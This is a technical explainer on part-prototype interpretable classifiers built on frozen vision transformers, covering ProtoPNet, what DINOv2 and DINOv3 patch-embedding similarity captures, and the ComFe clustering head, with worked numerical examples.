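# Interpretable classifier heads on frozen vision transformers: finding parts and exemplars in patch embeddings

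## Vision transformers, frozen features and explanations by parts

Part-prototype models classify an image by comparing its regions with stored examples of object parts, and these comparisons serve as the explanation. Early models were whole networks built for one task, such as telling bird species apart. Some recent ones consist of a small module on top of a large pretrained network, a vision transformer, whose weights are frozen (left unchanged).

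In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used ProtoPNet, the first model of this kind, to classify a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The explanation shows a box around the bird's head beside a picture of a woodpecker's head from the training set, with a similarity of 6.499. It also shows a box around the wing beside a training bird's wing, with a similarity of 4.392. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the species with the largest total. In this case it picked the right species.

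Each line of the explanation corresponds to a prototype, a vector that represents a part. Readers can't interpret a vector by looking at it, so the explanation shows an exemplar instead, which is a region of a training image that conveys what the prototype represents.

### From pixels to patch embeddings

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

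Each of these patches holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector that belongs to no patch at the front of the sequence.

The 257 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base size. Each layer has two steps:

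- z′ = Attention(Norm(z)) + z
- z_next = MLP(Norm(z′)) + z′

Here z is the whole set of vectors, and Norm rescales each of them. In the attention step, each vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all 257 vectors, with weights the network computes from the vectors themselves. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to their input, so the original vector for a patch remains part of the sum as information from other vectors is added.

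What comes out has the same layout as what went in. The 256 outputs that correspond to squares of the image are the patch embeddings, and the extra output, which serves as a summary of the whole image, is the class token. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues use "patch embeddings" for the vectors that enter the first layer. Work on part-based heads generally means the outputs.)

A convolutional network, the older standard in computer vision, combines only neighbouring positions in any one layer, whereas attention can carry information between any two positions in a single step. The embedding at the woodpecker's head therefore starts from the head's pixels but may come to include information about the wing or the tree. This context leakage is a problem for any explanation that draws a box around a square and presents it as the evidence.

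### Frozen backbones, heads and linear probes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network mainly on labelled images. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and takes its training task from the images themselves, such as producing matching outputs for two different crops of one photograph. To do this well, a network has to give similar outputs to similar content. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a family of vision transformers this way on 142 million images, with one objective for the class token and another for individual patches.

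Such a network can act as a frozen backbone, meaning that its weights stay fixed during training on a new task. Training updates only the head, a smaller module that makes predictions from the backbone's outputs. The simplest head is a linear probe. It has one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c for each class c, computes w_c · z + b_c from the backbone's output z (usually the class token), and picks the class with the highest value.

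Freezing the transformer lowers accuracy slightly. On ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Oquab and colleagues reached 86.5% with a linear probe on their largest model and 88.5% when they finetuned the whole network, both at 224 pixels. They used a finetuning recipe from earlier work without adjusting it, so finetuning can probably add more than 2 points.

The linear probe is the natural baseline for an interpretable head because both can use the same frozen network, so any difference in accuracy comes from the head. However, *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) points out that a linear head on the class token does not show which regions of the image were informative or which training images led to the prediction.

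### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and analyse it after training. These post-hoc methods include saliency maps, which colour the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and SHAP, which assigns each input feature a share of the output. Many of them work on almost any model, and they do not reduce accuracy because they leave training unchanged. The usual complaint is that the explanations lack faithfulness, meaning that they may not reflect what determined the output. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier evaluations in support of this complaint. Chen and colleagues add that a heat map at best shows where the evidence is, without offering an earlier case to compare it with.

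The alternative is a model that computes its prediction from the explanation itself. In ProtoPNet, the last layer adds up the same similarity scores that the explanation shows, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. This guarantee covers only the steps from the similarities onwards. The way the backbone turns pixels into vectors is as opaque as in any other deep network, and the picture of a woodpecker's head beside a score only illustrates a vector. A person who sees two similar heads may suppose that the model matched them on the red crown when it matched them on texture, or on a feature that has no name.

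### ProtoPNet's scoring rule

ProtoPNet predates the vision transformer and uses a convolutional backbone. For a 224-pixel image the backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, 49 patches in all. Each class has 10 prototypes, vectors of the same length as the patch vectors. For prototype p_j, the model measures the squared distance to every patch vector z, converts the distances to similarities and keeps the best one:

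s_j = max over z of log[ (‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the ratio finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score for class k is the weighted sum Σ_j w_kj s_j, and a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

Because the model takes the maximum, each line of the sheet depends on a single patch. If a photograph shows two woodpecker heads, their scores are not added together. The position of the highest-scoring patch also gives the location of the match. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against that of Brewer's sparrow.

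Training needs only a class label for each image, with no annotation of parts, and has three stages:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the classification error, the loss has a term that pulls some patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and a term that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
2. The procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. After this step the prototype is identical to the vector of a real image region, which becomes its exemplar.
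3. With everything else fixed, the procedure refits the weights w_kj. They start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 otherwise, and a penalty drives the latter towards zero, so that the final sheet contains little evidence of the form "not that species, therefore this one".

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers on six convolutional backbones, using photographs cropped to the bird. Its accuracy was close enough to theirs to start a line of research, ranging from 2.9 points above its plain counterpart with VGG-19 to 3.5 points below with ResNet-152.

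### Problems in the models that followed

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models, 42 of them about images, and found that the main open problem is the quality and number of prototypes. Many prototypes represent background, as one would expect from a loss that rewards any patch that separates the classes. If most photographs of a seabird contain water, a patch of water can serve as its prototype. Chen and colleagues noticed that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes usually show background, and they pruned those prototypes. This rule would miss a background that appears with only one species.

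The score sheets also grew long, with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, consider the resulting 2,000 prototypes overwhelming for a user. Three successors, PIP-Net, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, let classes share prototypes. ProtoPFormer, a version for vision transformers, added a loss that steers prototypes towards the foreground.

These models still retrained the backbone for each task, and class labels helped determine which patches counted as similar. Nauta and colleagues illustrate the danger of using labels this way with a toy dataset of clip art, where pictures in one class contain a sun or a dog and pictures in the other contain neither. A model trained on the assumption that images of one class share prototypes can achieve a low loss by using a single prototype for both sun and dog, which would give correct classifications but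 baffling explanations. PIP-Net counters this by first training its prototypes without labels, but it too finetunes the backbone afterwards.

Each added loss term adds a weight to tune, and Mannix and colleagues observe that most papers in the field report results on only three datasets and tune the settings separately for each. Elhadri and colleagues also note that training is longer and less stable than for an ordinary classifier, and that the prototypes differ from one training run to the next.

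A frozen foundation model (a network pretrained on broad data for use in many tasks) seemed to avoid many of these problems. If the backbone already places similar parts close together, the head does not have to learn that arrangement from class labels, and a small dataset cannot distort it. Mannix and colleagues expected this when they built ComFe, a head that groups the patches of each image before comparing them with prototypes. Turbé and colleagues were also encouraged by how well DINOv2 and similar models do at segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), which suggests that their patch embeddings describe what is at each location. A head on top of these embeddings might then mark the right region without special effort. Turbé and colleagues designed such a head, ProtoFM, which trains only about one million parameters.

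Good segmentation shows that a patch embedding contains local information, but not how much else it contains. Freezing the backbone also doesn't stop a head from using the background, which the features represent just as well as they represent the bird.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments. CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species, with a single point marking each visible body part. Stanford Cars contains photographs of 196 car models. PartImageNet contains ImageNet photographs in which annotators have outlined the parts of the objects. FunnyBirds, which Turbé and colleagues use for most of their measurements, contains synthetic birds with exact annotations of the beak, eye, foot, tail and wing.

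Whether a part is annotated with a point or an outline affects the results. With only a point, an evaluator has to draw a box around it and count a prototype as correct if it lands inside, and the box is the same size for an eye as for a wing.

### Three tests for an explanation by parts

Elhadri and colleagues find no consensus on how to evaluate these explanations, but most of the specific complaints in the literature concern three requirements. The woodpecker's score sheet can illustrate all three.

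A prototype has to mark the same part in different images, a property called part consistency. If a prototype marks the woodpecker's head, for example, it should also mark heads, not branches, in other photographs. The prototype for sun and dog lacks this consistency, and Turbé and colleagues call this kind of failure a semantic gap.

The marked region must be the region that produced the score. ProtoPNet draws its box by enlarging a 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. If the score depends on other pixels, the explanation is spatially misaligned. A perfectly consistent prototype can still have this fault, because it might mark the head in every photograph while the patch embedding there gets its information from the wing.

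Finally, the listed parts have to influence the prediction as much as the explanation indicates. In ProtoPNet, the contributions in the full explanation add up to the class score by construction, but they may be attributed to the wrong parts of the bird. If the explanation attributes a third of the score to the beak, removing the beak from the picture should lower the score by about that much, and changing parts that the explanation leaves out should make little difference. Blanking out pixels is a poor way to check this, as Turbé and colleagues note, because it produces images unlike any in the training data, which may by itself lower the score.

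## What cosine similarity between patch embeddings measures

A head on a frozen backbone cannot change the patch embeddings, so its explanations depend on what a comparison of those embeddings can detect. ComFe, like much other work on DINOv2, compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

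Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an example:

- a gull's wing, a = (2, 1, 2), of length 3
- an aircraft's wing, b = (4, 0, 3), of length 5
- a wheel, c = (1, 2, −2), of length 3

The cosine between the two wings is (8 + 0 + 6) / (3 × 5) = 0.93. The cosine between the gull's wing and the wheel is (2 + 2 − 4) / (3 × 3) = 0, and the cosine between the aircraft's wing and the wheel is −0.13. If the gull's wing were a prototype, the aircraft's wing would count as a close match and the wheel as unrelated.

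Doubling every entry of a vector doubles its length but leaves its cosine similarity to other vectors unchanged, whereas ProtoPNet's squared distance depends on length. The two measures rank patches identically once all vectors have length one, because then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

A cosine similarity of 0.9 can mean a close match in one backbone or layer and very little in another. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few embedding entries in its largest model take very large values in every patch of every image. If the three vectors above each had a fourth entry of 10, the cosine between the wings would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, and the cosine between the gull's wing and the wheel would rise from 0 to 0.92. The backbone's final normalisation step scales these entries down, and the paper recommends applying it before using the embeddings.

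### How training brings similar patches together

The cosine similarity formula gives a value for any two vectors, even random ones. Patches showing two different wings have similar embeddings only if training makes them similar, and DINOv2 was trained without labels for wings or any other parts.

Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Gradient descent updates the student, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Both objectives train the student to reproduce the teacher's output from different or incomplete input.

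The image-level objective starts from several random crops of one photograph, with random flips and colour changes. The student processes one crop and the teacher another. A small network on top of each class token then turns it into scores for a large number of categories, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher. The loss is

L_image = −Σ_k p_t,k log p_s,k

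The categories come from training, and nobody defines them. (Oquab and colleagues call the scores "prototype scores", but they are unrelated to the prototypes of an interpretable head.) With only two categories and a teacher output of 0.9 and 0.1, a student output of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, which falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the student's output matches the teacher's. If one crop shows a whole gull and the other mostly its wing, both should produce the same probabilities, so the network has to encode what the two crops have in common.

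For the patch-level objective, which comes from an earlier method called iBOT, the training procedure hides a random selection of patches from the student by replacing each with a learned placeholder. The teacher processes the complete crop. At every hidden position i, the student has to predict the teacher's probabilities for that patch:

L_patch = −Σ_i Σ_k p_t,ik log p_s,ik

If the hidden patch shows part of the gull's wing, the student can use only the head, the body and the sky to make its prediction. These indicate that a wing belongs there but reveal little about the exact arrangement of feathers, so the best prediction is one that would suit many wings. Because the teacher is an average of past students, its outputs probably also shift towards content that can be predicted from the surroundings. This would explain why the embedding of a wing patch depends more on the fact that it shows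 a wing than on its exact pixels.

A network could satisfy both objectives by producing the same output for every input. To prevent this, the procedure rebalances the teacher's scores within each batch to keep a few categories from dominating. Another loss term pushes vectors in a batch away from their nearest neighbours.

Neither objective compares patches from different photographs or contains a cosine between patch embeddings. The similarity between wing patches in different photographs is a by-product of training, so it needs separate evidence.

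Oquab and colleagues tested the patch-level objective by training models with and without it. They trained a linear layer to assign a category to each patch in ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with a category for every pixel. The score is the area where prediction and annotation overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over categories. Removing the objective lowered this score from 47.1% to 44.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.3%.

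Only the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, was trained from scratch with this procedure. The smaller models, including the ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L that ComFe uses, were trained to reproduce the large model's outputs for both the class token and the patches, without masking.

### Evidence that similar vectors mark similar parts

Part structure had already appeared in DINO, DINOv2's 2021 predecessor, which was trained with only the image-level objective. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir et al., 2021) studied DINO through its "keys", vectors that each attention step computes from the patch vectors to determine how much attention each patch receives. Keys gave slightly cleaner similarity maps than the output vectors.

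One study plotted the keys from 50 photographs of animals in five categories, with annotated body parts, in two dimensions so that similar keys lay close together. DINO's keys grouped mainly by body part, with heads of different animals near one another. The keys of a network with the same architecture trained on class labels grouped by animal, regardless of part. This is a reason to prefer a self-supervised backbone such as DINO for a classifier head that needs to find parts.

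Amir and colleagues then turned the keys into parts without any further training:

1. They pooled the keys from all the images and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors.
2. They kept the clusters that received much of the class token's attention in most of the images, which separated the foreground from the background.
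3. They clustered the foreground keys again, with as many clusters as they wanted parts, and cleaned up the outlines with a standard smoothing method.

This procedure found matching tyres, spokes, frames and saddles in one picture of a bicycle and one of a unicycle. It also worked across 1,500 images of different animals' faces.

Oquab and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to look for parts in DINOv2's patch embeddings. The first component separated the main object from the background. They discarded the background patches, ran a second analysis on the remaining patches from three images of the same category, and displayed the top three components as colours. Corresponding parts received the same colours despite differences in pose and style.

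They also matched patches between pairs of images. After removing the background, they computed the Euclidean distance between every patch embedding in one image and every patch embedding in the other. They then paired the patches to make the total distance as small as possible, which is an assignment problem, and kept only the most salient pairs. The wing of an aeroplane matched the wing of a bird, and parts of an elephant matched across large changes of pose.

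These demonstrations show that embeddings can line up with parts, but they use selected pictures and give no error rate. An assignment also always produces pairs, whether the matches are good or bad.

Oquab and colleagues used a linear layer on frozen patch embeddings to segment images from ADE20K. Their largest model scored 49.0%, compared with 31.8% for DINO and 62.9% for the best specialised system at the time. These scores are weaker evidence about parts than they seem, because the categories are things like buildings and animals. A gull's wing and head count as the same category, so a backbone could score well without separating them.

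Keypoint matching comes closer to what a part-based head needs. SPair-71k is a dataset of image pairs that show two different objects of one class, such as two different aeroplanes, with corresponding points marked on both. For each marked point in one image, the test finds the patch in the other image with the most similar embedding. Recall is the percentage of matches that land within a set distance of the correct point. Siméoni and colleagues ran this test on frozen backbones, along with a segmentation test and a test on NAVI, a dataset with several views of the same object:

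| Backbone | Training | ADE20K segmentation | NAVI recall | SPair recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEcore | images with text | 38.9 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 42.7 | 49.4 | 42.6 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | images only | 42.7 | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | images only | 49.5 | 60.1 | 56.1 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | images only | 55.9 | 64.4 | 58.7 |

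SigLIP 2 and Web-DINO have the same segmentation score but differ by more than 10 points on SPair, so good segmentation does not guarantee good part matching. DINOv2 scored 56.1%, higher than most of these backbones, but more than four in ten of its matches landed too far from the right place. DINOv3 scored only 2.6 points higher than DINOv2, despite a much larger gain in segmentation.

### Decline in long training, and DINOv3's remedy

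Siméoni and colleagues found that patch embeddings eventually deteriorate during long training runs. They tracked two models, one the size of the largest DINOv2 model and one with 7 billion parameters. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training in both, but segmentation performance declined after about 200,000 iterations. In the larger model, segmentation fell below its early level.

At 200,000 training iterations, a map of cosine similarity to one chosen patch was smooth and highlighted a well-defined region. By 600,000 iterations, many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen patch. The cosine similarity between the patches and the class token also rose, which means that the patch embeddings had moved towards the summary of the whole image and become less specific to their own parts of it.

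Their remedy, Gram anchoring, acts on the cosines themselves. Let X_S be a matrix whose rows are the student's patch embeddings for one image, scaled to length one. The product X_S X_Sᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, then contains the cosine between every pair of patches. A second matrix X_G holds the embeddings from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the decline. The additional loss is the sum of squared differences between the two tables of cosines:

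L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

If the gull's wing and the wheel came from the same image, and their cosine had risen from 0 in the early checkpoint to 0.4, the pair would add 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the loss. The factor of 2 is there because each pair appears twice in the table. The embeddings can change without adding to the loss as long as their similarities to one another stay the same.

Siméoni and colleagues applied Gram anchoring only after a million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The ADE20K score rose from 50.3% to 53.6%. It reached 55.7% when they gave the anchor, an early checkpoint, images at twice the resolution and averaged its output down to the normal grid. ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Using the checkpoint from the millionth iteration as the anchor hurt performance, as one would expect if its patch cosines had already deteriorated.

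The smaller DINOv3 models learned from the finished 7-billion-parameter model and did not show the problem, so they needed no anchoring during that training. Others have since adopted the method. *HERO* (2026) describes an encoder for microscope images of cancer tissue that was trained for 20,000 extra steps, anchored to a checkpoint from step 200,000.

### Where similarity and part identity separate

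A high cosine says that two embeddings resemble each other, and the resemblance may concern something other than which part the patches show.

**Left and right.** The two wings of an aeroplane, or its two engines, look much alike and serve the same purpose. The image-level objective trains the network to give the same output for a crop and its mirror image, so it does little to make the network encode which side is which. Amir and colleagues describe a related ambiguity within a single part, where all points on an animal's tail are equally similar by semantic content alone. To match points, they added information about neighbouring patches to each vector, used a middle layer that retains more positional information, and accepted only pairs in which each patch was the other's best match.

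The last precaution would not reliably prevent swaps between left and right. If each engine in one photograph is slightly more similar to the opposite engine in another photograph than to its true counterpart, both wrong pairs can be mutual best matches. SPair recall counts such a swap as a miss like any other, so it does not measure how often swaps happen. A wing prototype that matches either wing does little harm in a bird species classifier, but cosine similarity alone may not distinguish left from right in tasks where the side matters.

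Patch similarity does not always distinguish one object from another of the same kind. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO models of four sizes on ImageNet with and without the patch-level objective, keeping all other settings the same. The objective improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size. In the two smaller sizes, ViT-S and ViT-B, it also made patches harder to match between a crop and the full image. When they used patch similarities to follow objects through video, the ViT-B trained with the objective was more prone to confuse two overlapping dogs. Its similarity maps also spread over a whole building, while those of the ViT-B trained without the objective distinguished the windows.

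In the two larger sizes, ViT-L and ViT-H, matching stayed as good or improved, but in the last layer a linear model could recover less about the colour, edges and texture of each patch. If this carries over to DINOv2, a ViT-L might give similar embeddings to two bird heads whose plumage differs in ways that matter for identification. But these models were trained from scratch on 1.3 million images, while DINOv2's smaller models learned from a much larger model. ComFe reaches 89.2% on CUB with DINOv2's ViT-L, so that model's patch embeddings evidently retain enough detail to tell most of the 200 species apart.

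Later layers retain some information from the position vectors that the network adds at the start. Amir and colleagues found that DINO's early layers group patches mainly by position, its deep layers mainly by content, and its middle layers by both. In a middle layer, two patches of sky might have similar embeddings partly because both come from the top left corner. In a dataset of centred birds, where heads tend to occupy the same area, it would be hard to tell whether a prototype represents a head or a location. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues encoded relative positions instead, and randomly rescaled the coordinates during training to reduce such artefacts.

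In a 224-pixel picture of a whole bird, the eye may take up less than one patch, in which case the patch's embedding also describes the feathers around it. The SPair tests used larger images, 896 pixels wide for DINOv2 and 1,024 for DINOv3, which give 4,096 patches instead of 256. The recall measured in these tests may therefore overstate how well a head can locate parts at 224 pixels.

Enlarging the input can help even when it adds no new detail. Brondolo and Beaussant (2024), in *DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis*, segmented X-ray scans of rock samples and got their best results by enlarging 224-pixel crops to 560 pixels, which gives a 40 by 40 grid. Results kept improving with size, up to the largest their computing power allowed. Amir and colleagues instead let neighbouring patches overlap, which produces a finer grid without retraining. Both approaches require more computation,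 and neither removes context leakage.

**Choice of layer.** The best layer depends on what the similarity is for. In the 40-layer DINOv3 model, classification and segmentation improved steadily towards the last layer. Matching points on the same object across views, estimating depth and tracking objects through video worked best at around layer 32, but only slightly better than at the last layer, which Siméoni and colleagues consider a good default. An earlier layer needs its own normalisation, because the large entries described above are present there too and the final normalisation step does not always suit them.

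### Artefact patches and registers

Some large vision transformers produce a few patch embeddings that are far longer than the rest. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found these mostly in uniform areas of background and concluded that the network was using those patches for internal computation. Cosine similarity ignores the extra length, but the direction of such an embedding also no longer describes its own square of the image. A patch of empty sky could therefore end up in the same group as the bird, or match one of its prototypes.

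The remedy is to add register tokens to the input, which are extra learned vectors that, like the class token, belong to no patch. They take part in attention in every layer, so the network can use them for this computation instead of patches, and users discard their outputs. Siméoni and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models with and without four registers after 150,000 iterations. The registers eliminated the overlong patch embeddings, but ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe rose only from 86.4% to 86.6%, and ADE20K segmentation fell from 53.2% to 53.0%. Even with registers, DINOv2 did poorly at outlining objects without labels, which Siméoni and colleagues attributed partly to artefacts that remained in its patch embeddings.

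A part-based head reads the patch embeddings directly, so it is more exposed to these artefacts than a linear probe on the class token. Mannix and colleagues trained ComFe on versions of DINOv2 with and without registers:

| Backbone | ImageNet | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 83.0 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 77.5 |
| ViT-S with registers | 82.9 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
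| ViT-L | 86.7 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 83.9 |
| ViT-L with registers | 87.2 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 85.6 |

With ViT-L, registers improved accuracy on all nine datasets, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. With ViT-S, accuracy fell slightly on seven of the nine. Some of the ViT-S differences are probably due to chance. When Mannix and colleagues repeated training five times on the aircraft dataset with their default settings, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.9 points. The results fit their observation that registers help mainly in large models.

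Adding registers changed the explanations more visibly than the accuracy. Using ViT-L without registers on ImageNet, ComFe sometimes marked irregularly scattered patches as informative and missed the object the image was meant to show. With registers, the groups of patches followed the visible components of the image more closely, and Mannix and colleagues found no case where ComFe overlooked the relevant features. They judged this by inspecting examples and did not measure how often either version failed. The version without registers still classified 86.7% of the images correctly, so a user could not have detected the misplaced regions from its accuracy.

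## ComFe, a clustering head on a frozen transformer

ComFe, short for Component Features, attaches to a frozen vision transformer such as DINOv2 and classifies an image from its patch embeddings, without the class token. Mannix and colleagues released the first version in March 2024, and in the 2025 journal version they describe ComFe as the first interpretable head they know of.

Many of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel photograph show the same sky or the same wing, so comparing every patch with every prototype repeats much of the work. On ImageNet, where ComFe has 6,000 class prototypes, this would take about 1.5 million comparisons per image. ComFe instead sorts the patches into five groups and compares only the group centres with the class prototypes, which takes about 31,000 comparisons in all.

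The head therefore has two kinds of prototype:

- An image prototype is the centre of one group of patches within a single image. ComFe computes five new ones for every image.
- A class prototype is a learned vector that belongs to one class, or to the background, and is the same for all images.

Mannix and colleagues compare the image prototypes to ProtoPNet's prototypes, since both represent components of an image. The class prototypes play the role of the weights in ProtoPNet's last layer.

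### From patches to image prototypes

A two-layer transformer decoder produces the image prototypes. It starts from five learned vectors, called queries, which are the same for every image. This design comes from the Detection Transformer, an earlier model that used learned queries to detect objects in a scene. A standard decoder layer works like a vision transformer layer with one extra attention step, in which each of the five vectors receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patch embeddings. The decoder computes the weights by comparing the vector with the patches, and it does this eight times in parallel with different learned comparisons.

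After the second layer, the five vectors are the image prototypes. They differ from image to image because the patches differ, but each always starts from the same query, so it can play a similar role in different photographs. In Mannix and colleagues' CUB examples, the first prototype covers the bird's head, the second its wings and tail feathers, the third its body, and the last two the surroundings.

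The number of queries in ComFe does not grow with the number of classes. INTR, an earlier interpretable classifier with a similar decoder, has one query per class, so it would need 1,000 for ImageNet. INTR explains a prediction using the attention weights inside the decoder, whereas ComFe uses only the decoder's output.

ComFe's decoder outputs the cluster centres directly, whereas k-means computes each centre by averaging the vectors in its cluster. Only training encourages ComFe's centres to lie near patches, because the architecture does not force them to.

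### Soft assignment on a sphere

ComFe scales all embeddings and prototypes to length one, which places them on the surface of a sphere with several hundred dimensions. It then treats the patches as a mixture of five clusters on this sphere. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of the bell-shaped normal distribution. For a patch z and an image prototype p, its density is

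k(z, p; τ) = C exp( cos(z, p) / τ )

The density is highest where the patch points in the same direction as the prototype and decreases as the angle between them grows. The temperature τ sets how quickly it decreases, and the constant C makes the total probability equal to one. Because the squared distance between unit vectors depends only on the cosine of the angle between them, the density is also proportional to exp(−‖z − p‖² / 2τ), which is a normal distribution with variance τ, restricted to the sphere.

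ComFe uses a temperature of τ₁ = 0.1 for the patches, so a patch with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a prototype has about 20 times (e³) the density of one with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

In a second layer of the same kind, the class prototypes are the centres of von Mises-Fisher distributions over the image prototypes, with a lower temperature of τ₂ = 0.02. The two layers form a hierarchical mixture model, in which a class generates a component of the image, such as a wing, and the component generates patches. Classification uses Bayes' rule to infer the component from the patches and the class from the component.

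### From a patch to a prediction

If every image prototype is equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives the weight of image prototype p_j for patch z_i as a softmax over cosines:

w_ij = exp( cos(z_i, p_j) / τ₁ ) / Σ_m exp( cos(z_i, p_m) / τ₁ )

The five weights of a patch add up to one, so a patch on the border between wing and body can belong partly to both. The probability that image prototype p_j belongs to class k has the same form, except that the numerator adds up all the class prototypes of that class:

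q_jk = Σ_{l in class k} exp( cos(p_j, c_l) / τ₂ ) / Σ_{all l} exp( cos(p_j, c_l) / τ₂ )

The class probability of a patch combines the two, and the score of the whole image for class k is the highest probability that any patch gives to it:

P(k | z_i) = Σ_j w_ij q_jk

s_k = max over i of P(k | z_i)

(ComFe can also apply label smoothing, which gives each class prototype a slight association with the other classes. The formulas above leave it out.)

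A small example has two image prototypes, p₁ and p₂, and two class prototypes, one each for bird species A and B. A patch on the bird's wing has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to p₁ and 0.5 to p₂.

1. At temperature 0.1, the patch's weight for p₁ is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵) = 0.953, which leaves 0.047 for p₂.
2. The cosines of p₁ to the class prototypes are 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. At temperature 0.02, the probability of A is e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁷·⁵) = 0.924.
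3. The cosines of p₂ are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so the probability of A is e²⁰ / (e²⁰ + e²⁵) = 0.007.
4. The patch's probability for A is 0.953 × 0.924 + 0.047 × 0.007 = 0.88.

If no other patch gives A a higher probability, 0.88 is also the image's score for A.

Most of this confidence comes from a gap of 0.05 between two cosines, 0.60 and 0.55. Each additional 0.02 in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. If the two cosines were swapped, p₁ would favour B with the same probability, 0.924.

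ComFe displays the softmax value, not the cosine, beside the exemplar. A reader who sees a similarity of 0.92 next to a picture of another bird's wing could easily think the two wings are nearly identical. The cosine in the example is only 0.60, and the softmax value is 0.92 because the other class prototype is slightly further away.

The softmax also depends only on the differences between cosines, so cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 would give the same 0.924, even though a component with such low cosines hardly resembles either class prototype. A photograph of something outside the training classes could therefore receive a confident label. To detect such images, Mannix and colleagues multiply the class probability by the density of the image prototype under all the class prototypes, which is low when the image prototype is far from every class prototype.

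On ImageNet with the ViT-S backbone, this score reached an AUROC of 80.2% for unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet and 90.4% for images that differ more. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. NN-Guide, a specialised detection method, reached 76.6% and 94.5% on the same features. The density evidently helps distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but the ordinary explanation does not show it.

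### The background class

The class probabilities of a patch add up to one, so each patch has to be assigned to some class. If the only classes were bird species, training would count any answer but woodpecker as an error for every patch in a woodpecker photograph, including the tree and the sky. It would therefore push all the patches towards woodpecker, and the explanation would mark the whole picture.

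ComFe avoids this by adding a background class. Every training image has two labels, its own class and background, on the assumption that each image contains at least one uninformative patch. No annotation indicates which patches are uninformative.

The head has three prototypes for each class, and as many background prototypes as class prototypes overall. For CUB's 200 species, it has 600 species prototypes, many of which end up unused, and 600 background prototypes. A component equally similar to all 1,200 would receive a probability of 0.5 for background and 0.0025 for each species.

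In ComFe, "background" means whatever does not help distinguish the classes. If water appears in photographs of many species, a species prototype that matched water would raise the score of the wrong species in most of them, so training moves water to the background. Training also tends to move parts of the bird that look alike across species to the background, and on CUB this sometimes includes even the head. But the loss, like ProtoPNet's pruning rule, does not filter out water that appears with only one species.

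The final explanation includes a map of the image that colours each patch by its probability for the predicted class. Patches in the background class stay dark. When Mannix and colleagues trained ComFe on ImageNet without background prototypes, accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 82.6%, so the background class matters mainly for the explanation.

### The losses

Training adjusts the decoder, its queries and the class prototypes to minimise an unweighted sum of five loss terms, so there are no loss weights to tune for a new dataset. ComFe computes this loss after each of the two decoder layers and averages the results.

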